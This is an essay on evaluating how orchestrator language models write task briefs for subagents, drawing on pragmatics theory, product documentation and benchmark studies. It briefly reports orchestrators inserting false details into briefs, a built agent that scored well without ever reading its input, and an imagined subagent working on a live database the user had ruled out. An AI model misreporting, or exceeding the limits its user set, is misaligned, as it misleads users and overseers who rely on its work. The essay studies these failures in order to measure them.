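# Measuring how well orchestrator models brief their subagents

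## What an orchestrator tells a subagent

An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, starts other model instances, called subagents, to work on the parts, and combines their results. The text it writes to assign work to a subagent is the brief. Coding assistants and research tools now routinely work this way. One instance talks with the user and delegates jobs that need a lot of reading or searching. The subagent usually hasn't seen any of that conversation. If the user mentioned twenty messages ago that a folder is off limits, the subagent won't know unless the orchestrator includes this in the brief or the subagent happens to open a file that mentions it.

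An orchestrator can interpret a user's request perfectly and still cause a failure by leaving one sentence out of the brief. To find out how often that happens, and whether one model briefs better than another, we need to measure the brief itself. The outcome of the whole job is a poor substitute because it also depends on how capable the subagent is, so a job can succeed despite a bad brief or fail despite a good one.

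### How a subagent starts

A language model only produces text, so other software has to act on it. That software, the harness, runs the model's tools, starts subagents and decides what each instance gets to see. The programmer Simon Willison describes delegation as an agent dispatching "a fresh copy of itself" with a new prompt. In more detail:

1. The orchestrator calls a delegation tool and writes the brief as part of the call. In Hermes Agent, an assistant whose delegation tool Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation* documents, the call has one field for the goal and another for context. The agent program in OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference* requires only a single text field, the task; the model, working directory and time limit are optional.
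2. The harness opens a fresh context for the subagent. A context is everything a model instance can read when it acts: instructions, conversation, files and tool results. The brief goes in, together with some standing material.
3. The subagent works. It searches, opens files and runs commands, and the intermediate results stay in its own context. This is much of the point of having subagents. According to Cursor's *Subagents*, the code editor Cursor has a separate search subagent because exploring a codebase produces output that would bloat the main conversation.
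4. The subagent's last message goes back to the orchestrator as its report. In the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, Anthropic returns this message verbatim, though the orchestrator may shorten it before the user sees anything.

In Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, the orchestrator can also send corrections to a running subagent or resume one that has finished. Anyone scoring briefs therefore has to choose whether to score only the first message or everything the orchestrator sent before the work was done. An orchestrator that briefs badly but corrects itself quickly will get very different scores under the two choices. No Claude Code subagent has the tool for asking the user a question, but by default a subagent can start subagents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation, so a rule from the user may have to pass through three briefs.

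### What the subagent can read besides the brief

A subagent's fresh context is rarely empty. Most products add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions written in advance for that type of subagent, and many add files containing the project owners' rules. Some can also copy the conversation itself. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a new agent can start with the full history or only the last few turns, according to *Chapter 12* of an online book, which is based on an outside reading of the source code. OpenAI itself documents which settings the subagent inherits.

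| Product | Standing material besides the brief | Access to the earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | System prompt, project instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository's state, preloaded skills (packaged instructions), tools | None by default; all of it in a "fork" |
| Hermes Agent (Nous Research) | System prompt built from the goal and context fields, project instruction files, tools | None in ordinary delegation; a review command copies the last ten messages |
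| Cursor (Cursor) | The subagent type's own prompt, the parent's tools | None |
| OpenClaw (OpenClaw) | Shared runtime rules, startup files from the agent's workspace | None by default outside threads; a copy on request |
| Codex (OpenAI) | The parent's sandbox policy, and its model and tool settings unless someone sets others | Full or recent history, on the outside reading |

These differences determine how much an omission from the brief matters. Suppose a project's instruction file contains the rule about the forbidden folder. An ordinary Claude Code subagent loads that file, so it gets the rule even if the orchestrator leaves it out. The built-in subagents Explore and Plan skip the file to keep research fast and cheap, so they don't get the rule unless the orchestrator includes it. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach these subagents, because the orchestrator still has them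 when it reads the results. If a rule must reach them, Anthropic tells users to restate it when they ask for the delegation.

A fork starts with the parent's whole conversation, so the brief only has to cover what to do next, and a terse one may be good. OpenClaw nonetheless recommends forks only for work that depends on the conversation, and calls them "not a replacement for writing a clear task prompt". If the conversation is too long to copy, the subagent starts in a clean context and the harness attaches a note saying so. An orchestrator that wrote three words because it expected a shared history has then given them to a subagent without that history. A study of briefs needs to record what the harness loaded in order to distinguish these cases.

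### An invented example: the invoice export

The following case is invented. A user complains to an orchestrator that the monthly export of invoices has become far too slow. They talk it over, and the orchestrator decides to have a subagent rewrite the database query behind the export. Six things in the conversation matter to that job:

1. The export must finish in under five minutes.
2. The columns must stay in their present order.
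3. The work may use only the test database.
4. The user has already tried an index on the customer number, and it failed.
5. Any change to rounding needs the accountant's approval.
6. The subagent should return the code change with timings.

Four other things came up that are irrelevant to the query. The company is getting a new logo, which will have to be added to the invoice template. A contractor wrote the original export. A colleague likes to receive the file by email, and last month's file went out on a Tuesday.

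The orchestrator then writes this brief:

> Rewrite the database query behind the monthly invoice export so the export finishes in under five minutes. Keep the columns in their current order. Rounding may need a look. The company is getting a new logo. Return the code change with timings.

The brief covers items 1, 2 and 6 in full but omits items 3 and 4, and it words item 5, which was a condition, almost as an invitation. It reads well, and nothing in it suggests a gap. A diligent subagent could therefore run its timings against the live database, spend an hour building the index that has already failed, and tidy up the rounding too. The mention of the logo does little harm because it adds only one sentence to read.

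Items 2, 3 and 5 are constraints, which limit how the subagent may do the task. Item 4 is a finding, which saves the subagent effort but doesn't restrict what it may do. Leaving out either kind counts as an omission, but a missing constraint is more serious because it can lead to damaged customer records rather than a wasted afternoon.

### What the official advice asks for

Later guidance keeps repeating the advice in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025. The system has a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel. Anthropic concluded that a brief should include the objective, the format for results, advice about which tools and sources to use, and the boundaries of the task. It had started with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", but one subagent studied the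 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Lecture slides from UT Austin present the four parts as a "four-field contract" and add a budget and a stopping rule. In their example, the objective is to find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. The output is a cause, evidence by file and line, and one minimal fix. The tools field lists the folders to search. Under the boundaries, the subagent must not redesign the build system and must stop after one falsifiable cause or twelve minutes.

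Other guidance focuses on the facts a subagent lacks. Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation advises putting file paths, error messages and decisions directly into the prompt. Nous Research gives "Fix the error" as an example of a bad brief, because it is meaningless to a reader who has seen no error. Its good example names the file and line, quotes the error message, explains that one function returns nothing when a request lacks a content type, and adds the project's location and Python version. Cursor has a standing instruction that tells its orchestrator to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context", which a staff member quoted in reply to a complaint by Kolev in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*. Kolev objected to the orchestrator's own additions to the brief, so users evidently don't always want more detail.

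Some advice that seems to be about briefs is about the user's instructions to the orchestrator, which then writes the brief itself. OpenAI says that a good subagent prompt should explain how to divide the work, whether to wait for all the agents and what to return, but this advice is for users who ask Codex to use subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* likewise tells users that "Explore how payments work" is better than "explore everything".

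The four parts come from people who watched a great many runs, and the semiconductor story is a believable account of what goes wrong without them, but it is still an anecdote. The same post reports that the multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. That figure doesn't measure the effect of a better brief, because it compares two whole architectures, one of which also uses far more computation.

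The invoice brief shows a further limit of the four headings. It has an objective, an output format and at least one boundary, the column order. A grader checking only for the four headings would mark it down just for not mentioning tools, and adding "use SQL" would fix that, but the accountant's approval would still be missing. A failed earlier attempt doesn't clearly fit under any of the headings, though the Agent SDK's mention of decisions and error messages is closer. Checking whether a brief has the right parts is separate from checking whether it passes on the information the orchestrator had, and only the second check requires reading the conversation.

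### Four other things that can go wrong

A delegated job can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with how the orchestrator worded the assignment.

An orchestrator may write an excellent brief and still be wrong to delegate, for example when the job would take only two minutes. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, describes teams that spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs and then found that better prompting of a single agent did as well. Multi-agent versions typically used three to ten times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, for equivalent tasks. Products also differ in who decides whether to delegate. At most settings of OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, the model waits until the user asks for subagents, but at the highest, Ultra, it may delegate unprompted.

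Anthropic recommends dividing a task by what each part needs to know, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. If a different agent writes the tests, it won't know why the code is written as it is, and every message between the two agents loses some information. This is a problem with the division rather than the brief, because a brief that made up for a bad division would have to contain most of the first agent's reasoning, and dividing the task would then save nothing.

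The semiconductor case could be a failure to divide the work or a failure to word the briefs clearly. The lead agent may never have split the topic by period and region, or it may have done so and left the split out of the briefs. The subagents would have received the same vague sentence either way. One could tell the two apart by comparing the briefs with the lead agent's plan, which this system saves as text.

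Choosing the subagent is also a separate step. Claude Code's orchestrator picks a type by reading a short description of each one, and it can choose badly, for instance by sending the invoice query to a type that is only allowed to read files. A user can force the choice by naming the subagent. The orchestrator still writes the brief, as Anthropic points out, so a well-chosen subagent can still receive incorrect instructions.

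That leaves the subagent's own skill. Nous Research suggests using an expensive model as the orchestrator and a cheap one for the subagents, reasoning that carrying out a subtask with a clear goal and full context usually takes less judgement than devising it. The saving depends on the brief supplying that context. Given the invoice brief as it stands, a strong subagent might find a record of the failed index in the project's files and hesitate before touching a live database, while a cheaper one might do neither. The brief is identical in both runs, so a measure that scored it differently in each would be measuring the subagent instead.

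### Briefs, reports and notes to a successor

A handoff is any message by which one agent or person passes work to another, and much of the research on handoffs concerns messages other than briefs. One such message is the report a subagent sends back to the orchestrator. The orchestrator knows what it asked for, so it can notice that the timings are missing. Software can do part of the checking. In Hermes Agent, the orchestrator can attach a schema, a formal description of the fields an answer must have, and the harness returns a report that doesn't fit once for correction. No schema would catch the missing test database in the invoice brief, and the subagent doesn't know that the user mentioned one.

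The third kind is a note to a successor, which an agent writes for whoever continues the same task, often itself at a later stage. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to memory before it starts any subagents, because the harness cuts off a context that grows past 200,000 tokens. A successor takes over all the unfinished work, while a subagent takes over only one part, so the writer of a brief has to select the information relevant to that part as well as preserve it. A study of how much information survives in notes or summaries tests only whether it is preserved. For example, the new logo belongs in a note to whoever will finish the invoice project, but not in the brief for the query.

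## What theories of communication require of a brief

Writing a brief means choosing the information a subagent needs. People make similar choices whenever they talk, and philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how to make them well. Their theories mostly concern conversation, in which the listener can look confused, interrupt or ask questions. A subagent usually gets one message and starts work, so some of the theories apply to briefs better than others.

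### The four maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that a conversation is normally a joint effort with a purpose both sides accept, and that each side expects the other to contribute what the purpose requires at that stage. Grice called this the cooperative principle. Under it come four groups of more specific rules, the maxims, and the invoice brief breaks all of them:

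| Maxim | What the speaker should do | Fault in the invoice brief |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | No mention of the test database or the failed index; an unnecessary mention of the logo |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | A hint that the rounding needs work, which the user never gave |
| Relation | Be relevant | The logo has no bearing on the query |
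| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly | "May need a look" could mean inspect, report or repair |

The table makes the brief look worse than it is because some faults appear twice. The logo comes under both quantity and relation, and the rounding sentence is both unclear and unfounded, so a grader who simply added up broken maxims would count each of these faults twice. Grice noticed the overlap and suspected that a rule about relevance might remove the need for a rule against saying too much. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey by Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), reports that attempts to program the maxims directly have had trouble because the maxims overlap and specify so little.

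The mention of the logo may also do more harm than its length suggests. Grice noted that superfluous information can waste time, raise side issues, or mislead hearers who assume the speaker had a reason for including it. A subagent that assumes this might conclude that the export must leave room for a new logo. In one of Grice's analogies, a helper hands over an oven cloth while the cook is still mixing the cake. The cloth would be useful later, just as the detail about the logo would be useful to whoever edits the invoice template.

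The same assumption can make an omission worse. Listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker could have said but didn't. In an example from Fried and colleagues, if someone says that some of the apples are red, we infer that others aren't. The invoice brief contains one clear restriction, the column order. A reader who trusts the writer to be cooperative may infer that no other restriction matters, and the sentence about columns would then make the live database look safer. One could test this by deleting that sentence and checking whether subagents become more careful.

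The maxim of Quality is hard to apply to a brief because much of a brief consists of instructions, and an instruction such as "keep the columns in their current order" is neither true nor false. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest judging a directive by whether it fits means to ends and whether the listener has reason to pursue the end. In delegation the end is the user's, so the test is whether the instruction serves what the user asked for. An invitation to change the rounding fails this test. Grice conceded that he had stated the maxims too narrowly, as if talk aimed only at exchanging information, and that they would need to be extended to cover directing other people's actions.

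Grice's maxim of relation is only "Be relevant", and he admitted that he found the questions behind it "exceedingly difficult". Almost everything in a brief depends on those questions, because nobody can say how much information the brief's purpose requires without knowing which information is relevant to it.

### Relevance as effect weighed against effort

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, call information more relevant to someone the more worthwhile the difference it makes to their picture of the world, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Their example is Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken and asks her host what is for dinner. "We are serving meat" is true and of some use. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant, because it implies everything the vaguer answer does, and more. The host could also reply that either they are serving chicken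 or seven squared minus three is not 46. Mary would learn the same thing, but this answer is less relevant because she would have to do the sum.

Suppose a subagent may use only the test database. A brief that says "Be careful with the data" leaves out which database to use, while "Use only the test database" states the rule in full. An orchestrator that pastes the whole conversation into the brief also passes on the rule, but the subagent has to find it among unrelated details about a logo, a contractor and a delivery.

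The theory offers only comparisons like these, as Wilson and Sperber stress. They think that processing time may be countable but that the strength of a conclusion probably isn't. If two briefs take equal effort to read, the one with the greater effect is more relevant, and if they have equal effect, the easier one is. The theory may not rank two briefs when one contains more but takes longer to read, which is the usual choice when writing a brief. Counting tokens is an obvious substitute for measuring effort when the reader is a model, but it ignores inference. The answer with the sum in it takes more inference to understand, though it is only a few words longer.

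Wilson and Sperber also disagree with Grice about why listeners expect relevance. Grice attributes the expectation to a cooperative principle, but they think it arises because anyone who addresses us implies that the message is worth our effort. In their view, we therefore try the easiest interpretations first and stop at the first one that is relevant enough. A subagent that read its brief this way would stop at "tidy up the rounding". Whether models do read this way is an open question, since the theory is about how human minds evolved, and it has had critics even as an account of humans. Levinson (1989), in *A review of Relevance*, called the book that introduced it "bold and highly controversial".

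Facts that the subagent could look up are a hard case for any such definition. If the brief doesn't name the file that contains the query, the subagent notices at once, searches for it and loses perhaps a minute. The failed index may also be recorded in the project's files, but the subagent has no reason to search for a failure it doesn't know about. Whether the subagent will notice the gap therefore matters more than whether the answer exists somewhere. A measure that ignored every omission of a findable fact would miss the omission of the failed index, while one that penalized them all would reward orchestrators for copying whole files into their briefs.

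The relevance of a constraint that matters only if something goes wrong is even harder to judge. The accountant's approval becomes important if the new query changes how amounts round, and most rewrites wouldn't. A study that judged relevance from a run where rounding never came up would class the sentence about it as padding. Wilson and Sperber's definition counts the sentence as relevant because it tells the subagent about a condition, but the definition leaves out the odds and stakes that determine how useful that knowledge is. Suppose one rewrite in fifty changes the rounding, and correcting the invoices takes two working days, or 960 minutes. Leaving out the condition then adds an average of about 19 minutes of work per rewrite, while reading it takes seconds. These figures are invented, but with anything like them the constraint belongs in the brief, even though it would make no difference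 in 49 runs out of 50. Anyone testing briefs by rerunning tasks has to make sure that some runs include a rewrite that changes the rounding.

### A reader who cannot ask back

Whether a fact changes anything for a reader depends on what the reader already has. Common ground is the part of that knowledge which both sides share and take each other to share. Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, ties it to a basis, such as a scene that two people are both looking at. A proposition is common ground for them if three things hold:

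1. Both have the information that the basis exists.
2. The basis indicates to both that they both have this information.
3. The basis indicates the proposition to both.

The user's remark about the test database fails at step one, because the subagent never saw the conversation. A rule in a project's instruction file can pass all three steps only if the subagent loads the file and the orchestrator knows that it does. Claude Code's Explore subagent skips the file, so an orchestrator could easily assume the rule is shared when it isn't. People make this mistake too, because each person can act only on their own belief about what is shared. Clark imagines examining a shell on the beach with his son and later asking what the boy thought of the snail shell. The son, who took it for a conch, replies "What snail shell?", which reveals the error. A subagent with no way to reply can't reveal the orchestrator's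 mistake like that.

Clark also distinguishes what people share as members of the same community from what they share through personal experience. Two instances of the same model share a lot of communal knowledge, including English and database queries, but they share no personal history unless the conversation is copied from one to the other. So a brief can skip general explanations and focus on what happened in the orchestrator's conversation.

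Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood, perhaps by nodding or making a fitting reply. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Because people try to minimise their joint effort, speakers often start with something vague and let the listener's questions clarify it. "Research the semiconductor shortage", the instruction that went wrong in Anthropic's research system, would be a good opening between colleagues because the listener would ask which shortage the speaker meant.

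A brief is more like a letter. Clark and Brennan's framework lists eight features that a medium may offer. According to the summary on the website Garden Patch, written correspondence has three of them: messages come in sequence, the reader can reread them, and the writer can revise them before sending. The two sides don't share a place, can't see or hear each other, and can't respond while the other is still writing. The orchestrator may first see evidence of a misunderstanding in the subagent's report, after the subagent has run its timings on the live database. Letting subagents ask questions would help with the file name but do little for the database, because the subagent would have to suspect a restriction before asking about it.

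### A writer who anticipates the reader

The Rational Speech Act model puts the idea of fitting a message to its reader into numbers. The speaker imagines a literal listener, who starts with certain expectations and adjusts them by what the words literally mean. In the version given by VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, the speaker chooses the message u that maximises

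log P(w | u) − C(u)

Here w is the state of affairs the speaker wants to convey, u is the message, P(w | u) is the probability the listener gives w after reading u, and C(u) is the cost of u. A pragmatic listener infers which state of affairs would have led such a speaker to choose u. The probability of w given u is then proportional to P(u | w) × P(w), where P(w) is the probability the listener gave w before reading u.

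Suppose that without any instruction the subagent would pick the test database half the time. The score without an instruction is the natural logarithm of 0.5, which is −0.69. Adding "Use only the test database" raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0. If each of the five words subtracts 0.05, the score with the sentence is −0.25, so the brief is better with it. But if the project's settings point to the test database by default, and the subagent would pick it 95% of the time anyway, the score without the sentence rises to −0.05 and the brief is better without it.

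This is bad advice for a brief, because saving five words doesn't justify a one-in-twenty chance of running experiments on live customer data. The formula rewards being understood but has no term for the harm a misunderstanding can do, so a version for briefs would need one. The formula also takes w as given, so if the orchestrator has forgotten the test database, w doesn't include it, and a brief that omits it can still score perfectly.

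Fried and colleagues note two further limits. In the model, speakers choose from a known, fixed set of messages, whereas an orchestrator can write anything. Most applications also cover only a single turn, though this matters less here because a subagent often gets only one.

### Two conditions for an instruction the reader can act on

VanderHoeven and colleagues turned the maxims into conditions on a single instruction. Their setting resembles delegation, because the agents share a goal but nobody has all the information needed to reach it. Call D the set of propositions that follow from the speaker's private information, W the set already true in the current state of the shared world, and U the set the instruction conveys, counting every way of reading it. An instruction is fully actionable if it meets both of these conditions:

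1. Admissibility: every proposition in U belongs to D, and at least one isn't already in W.
2. Recoverability: the ratio |U ∩ D| ÷ |U ∪ (D − W)| equals 1.

The top of the ratio counts the accurate content of the instruction. The bottom counts everything the instruction conveys together with everything the speaker knows that still needs saying. (In the full proof, VanderHoeven and colleagues also subtract what the speaker has said in earlier turns.)

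The conditions predict the effect of breaking each maxim. An inaccurate instruction breaks quality, and one about something already settled breaks relation. In both cases the reader has no valid target and the action should fail. Omission and padding break quantity, and ambiguity breaks manner. These lower the ratio, so the reader should still be able to act, but will often do the wrong thing. A more capable reader should recover more from an instruction with a low ratio, but cannot make up for a missing target. VanderHoeven and colleagues call every such lapse "flouting", even an accidental one. Grice kept that word for breaking a maxim so blatantly that the hearer looks for a hidden meaning. Leaving out the test database is instead a quiet violation, which Grice noted is liable to mislead.

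The ratio is easy to compute for the invoice brief if W stands for whatever the subagent can already read. The orchestrator has six relevant items and the brief conveys three of them in full. The result then depends on some bookkeeping:

| How one counts | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The rounding sentence conveys nothing | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| The rounding sentence conveys item 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| The rounding sentence is a claim with no basis in what the orchestrator knew | 3/7 = 0.43 |
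| As in the top row, but the subagent already has the test-database rule from a project file | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| As in the top row, but the brief also repeats one relevant fact the subagent already had | 4/7 = 0.57 |

In the bottom row, oddly, telling the subagent something it already knew improved the score. VanderHoeven and colleagues hold that padding lowers the ratio, but their proof defines padding as content outside D, meaning content the speaker has no basis for. A true but superfluous fact adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, so a complete brief keeps its ratio of 1 and an incomplete one moves closer to 1 with each such fact. Fourteen of them would raise the invoice brief to 17/20, or 0.85, with the test database still missing. VanderHoeven and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a speaker may need a familiar fact to anchor a new one, as when a block already on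 the board helps to locate the next. That is a fair reason to count anchors, but familiar facts that anchor nothing count just as much.

The logo isn't in the table because D, W and U contain only task-relevant propositions, and the theory takes that set as given. If the logo is outside the set, mentioning it doesn't change the ratio. If it is inside, the orchestrator has seven items to pass on, and the brief scores 4/7 with the logo and 3/7 without it. So whoever draws up the set decides what is relevant, and the ratio only measures how much of that reached the subagent. The set is obvious in a block puzzle, but for a brief somebody has to compile it, and doing that without an answer key is a separate problem.

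The proof also makes the division between the maxims less clear. Padding puts something outside D into U, and so does an ambiguous sentence if one of its readings is wrong. Both therefore also fail admissibility, which requires everything in U to belong to D. Only omission fails the second condition alone. The claim that a stronger reader recovers more can't hold for omissions, because even a perfect reader recovers only what the instruction contains. A strong subagent might guess the rule about the test database or find it in a file, but it can't recover the rule from a brief that omits it.

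### The block-building experiment

To test the predictions, VanderHoeven and colleagues used a simulated building game. Three language models, the Directors, each see one side of a three-by-three-by-three structure of coloured blocks. On each of 20 turns, another model, the Builder, either follows a Director's instruction to place or remove one block or asks for clarification. Like briefs, the Directors' messages assign work to a reader who lacks information, but they come from three senders, and the next turn offers a chance to correct mistakes. People playing with real blocks rely heavily on such chances. In one transcript, they exchange 23 remarks in half a minute, many about whether something is green or yellow, before the builder removes a block.

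VanderHoeven and colleagues began with games in which nothing was hidden. A lone Builder that saw all three views raised the share of correctly placed blocks by 62 to 64 percentage points and finished above 92%. When Directors gave the instructions, the gain was only 10 to 16 points, even though every agent still saw all the views. Communication may not account for all of that difference, because the lone Builder also had an aid that suggested three legal moves per turn, based on the real target structure. The Builder in the group had to choose among the Directors' instructions and had a tool for trying them out.

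Even so, the small gain is hard to reconcile with a corollary of the theory. According to the proof, when everyone has the same information and knows the goal, readers can work out the right action themselves, and irrelevant or ambiguous instructions do little harm. The Builder had the information and the group still did poorly, although the rules required the Builder to work from the instructions. A forked subagent is in a similar position, since it has the whole conversation but may still get a bad brief.

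Hiding the views made things worse. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with 40 games per cell and GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder. Before the Builder commits to a move, the tool estimates how far each instruction would advance the structure towards the goal.

| Prompt to the Builder | GPT-4.1-mini Directors, tool | GPT-4.1-mini Directors, no tool | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, tool | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, no tool |
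|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Read literally | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Infer what the Director means | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

Prompting the Builder to infer the Directors' meaning helped when the older model gave the instructions and the tool was available, but the gain was of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05). With GPT-5.4-mini as Director, the prompt made no clear difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the newer model already writes instructions a literal reader can follow. They may be right, but with standard errors of around 1.6 points, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The tool raised the average in all six comparisons, by as much as 8.8 points. However, its estimates depend on the goal, which a subagent with a poor brief cannot see, so better interpretation of the instructions may not be the main reason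 for the gain.

VanderHoeven and colleagues tested each maxim separately, using a different proxy for each. For quality, an LLM judge checked whether an instruction had the right colour, size and layer, and moves succeeded more often when more of these were right. The judge is a weak point, though. For one specially trained Director, it rated the layer correct in 90% of the sampled messages, while a second judge model rated it correct in 49%. For relation, they looked at Directors that kept giving instructions about a side that was already complete, and following those instructions led to more failed moves. For ambiguity, they looked at messages that gave two instructions at once, which had almost no effect.

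They used message length as a stand-in for quantity. Long messages from one untrained Director tended to cause more failed moves by the older Builder, but across all Directors, longer messages to that Builder failed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.07). VanderHoeven and colleagues accept that a short instruction fails because of what it omits, which length doesn't capture. The experiment therefore hardly tests omission, the most serious fault in the invoice brief. They ranked the maxims by severity (quality, relation, quantity, then manner) according to how statistically significant each effect was. Because the stand-ins for the maxims were so different, we can't use the ranking to judge whether a missing constraint does more damage than an irrelevant sentence.

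### Readers that check instructions for faults

The reader of a message can also use the maxims as a checklist. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests this with GPT-4 agents that help a person collect gems from a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. Like a brief, each of the person's messages tells an agent what to do. The agents received 55 instructions across 25 grids, of which 20 were clear, 13 ambiguous, 11 impossible to carry out, 6 irrelevant and 5 incomplete. One version of the agent had to name the maxim an instruction broke before responding. It then inferred what was missing from incomplete instructions and asked for clarification of the other faulty ones. The comparison version had the same background and worked examples, but without the maxims.

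The agent with the maxims chose the correct actions 95.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the agent without them, and its replies were just over half as long. When the person asked for "the red keys", it saw that two red doors blocked the gem and fetched two keys, while the other agent fetched one. The agent with the maxims caught all five incomplete instructions but also flagged three of the 20 clear ones as incomplete.

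The only rater in Saad and colleagues' study was the paper's primary author. The agent with the maxims also had an extra reasoning step, so part of its advantage may come from that step rather than from the maxims. The more important limit for briefs is that a subagent can flag only the gaps it can detect from its surroundings. The agent in the study could find what the instruction lacked by counting the doors in the grid, but the invoice subagent may find nothing in its files that points to the test database.

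## Counting the constraints a brief leaves out

A subagent can't point out a gap it has no way of noticing, so the check has to come from someone who can see what the orchestrator saw. That person (or program) lists everything the orchestrator knew that mattered to the subtask, then looks for each item in the brief. The missing share is the omission rate:

omission rate = relevant items the orchestrator had but left out ÷ relevant items the orchestrator had

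The invoice brief omits two of the six relevant items, the test database and the failed index, so its omission rate is 2/6, or 33%. It includes three others intact and one, the accountant's approval, in weakened form.

### What to put on the list

Like VanderHoeven and colleagues' ratio, the rate depends on which items someone counts as relevant. If only constraints count, the invoice brief has three to pass on and omits one. The rate is still 33%, but the failed index no longer affects it. Constraints should have a separate rate because an average over all six items gives them no extra weight. Anything the subagent receives by another route should not be counted. If a project file supplies the test-database rule, the brief omits one of the remaining five items, and its overall rate falls to 20%.

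An omission counts as a mistake only if the orchestrator also had the item in its context when it wrote the brief. If the user first mentions the test database after the subagent has started, the orchestrator made no mistake by leaving it out. The same is true of a rule that the harness had already removed from the orchestrator's context to shorten a long conversation. The user's transcript may still show that rule, so a study needs a record of what the model could read when it delegated.

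A program can easily check whether the brief passes on a field name or a file path by searching for it. But a search for "test database" would miss "don't touch production", which expresses much the same rule. An LLM judge can recognise paraphrases, but its instructions must specify how much weakening to tolerate. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed their judge to count a constraint as lost if the text weakened it so much that a later assistant couldn't recover it. By that standard, "Rounding may need a look" is a loss, and the invoice brief's omission rate rises to 50%, or 67% for the constraints alone. Recording each item as intact, weakened or omitted is safer than reporting a single rate that hides this choice. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies weakening as a separate failure.

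### Padding and invention

An orchestrator can reduce its omission rate to zero by pasting its entire context into the brief, which in a real session may include thousands of lines of tool output. So the omission rate has to be paired with precision, the share of items in the brief that are relevant. The invoice brief has five items, of which four are relevant, so its precision is 80%. Pasting in all ten items from the conversation would lower it to 60%. A brief that reads only "Use only the test database" has perfect precision but an omission rate of 83%.

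Researchers who evaluate summaries already use such a pair. *UniSumEval* (2024) defines completeness as the share of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, and conciseness as the share of summary sentences that match a key fact. The omission rate is one minus completeness. Conciseness transfers less well because its unit is the sentence, and a single sentence containing the column rule and nine remarks about the logo would count as relevant. Anyone scoring briefs should split sentences into separate items first. *FineSurE* (2024), an earlier method with the same two scores, recommends that people draw up the key facts, since they know the priorities of their field. (Extracting the list automatically is a separate problem.)

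Neither score shows whether the text is true, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) notes. This is a serious gap for briefs, because orchestrators can add false details to them. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues gave orchestrators lists of book titles and asked for the release year of each, without mentioning that the titles were books. When the orchestrators had to delegate the searches, they often added a description to the brief, such as "novel" or "film". GPT-5's additions were right 93% of the time for books that came out before its training data ended, but only 6% of the time for newer ones. For the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it told the subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title, and the subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

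That brief omitted nothing, because the user had supplied only a title and a question. Its fault was adding a false remark about the song, and a precision score would reflect that only if we counted items with no basis in the orchestrator's context as well as irrelevant ones. We should count the two kinds separately, because the false remark sent the subagent looking for entirely the wrong thing.

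### One field name in 292 builds

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, audited real briefs for a single item that a program can detect. In their benchmark, a model interviews a simulated business user and then builds an AI agent for the business, such as one that reviews contracts for policy breaches. Their harness has an orchestrator conduct the interview and a subagent write the code. The subagent sees two free-text fields written by the orchestrator, plus any files in a shared workspace. The orchestrator is told to "include relevant context" but isn't asked to copy technical details word for word.

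The item is the name of a data field. When someone sends the finished agent a document, the document arrives in a field called file_data. The orchestrator's own instructions contain this name, so there is no doubt that it had it. Srivastava and colleagues searched the finished code for the name and, where it was missing, searched the orchestrator's messages as well. They did something similar for the fields that the agent's answers must contain, which the orchestrator had to find out from the business user. Each failure then went under one of three causes:

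- Hand-off loss: the orchestrator had the field name, but none of its messages to the subagent contained it.
- Elicitation gap: the orchestrator never obtained the name from the user.
- Implementation error: the subagent received the name and still got the code wrong.

Hand-off losses, elicitation gaps and implementation errors look the same from the outside, since in each case the agent doesn't work. Only a hand-off loss is a fault in the brief. Of the 25 failures involving the answer fields, 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors, so blaming every missing field on the brief would have nearly doubled the count of hand-off losses.

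In one build with Claude Opus 4.8, the orchestrator's brief for a contract reviewer left out the input format, saying only that the document's text "is whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed and wrote code that looked for fields called content, data and b64. The resulting agent never saw a contract, yet it scored 0.37 on reviewing them. Another build, whose brief told the subagent to "base64-decode its file data", scored 0.50. It would be hard to tell from the outcome scores alone that the first agent had no contracts to read.

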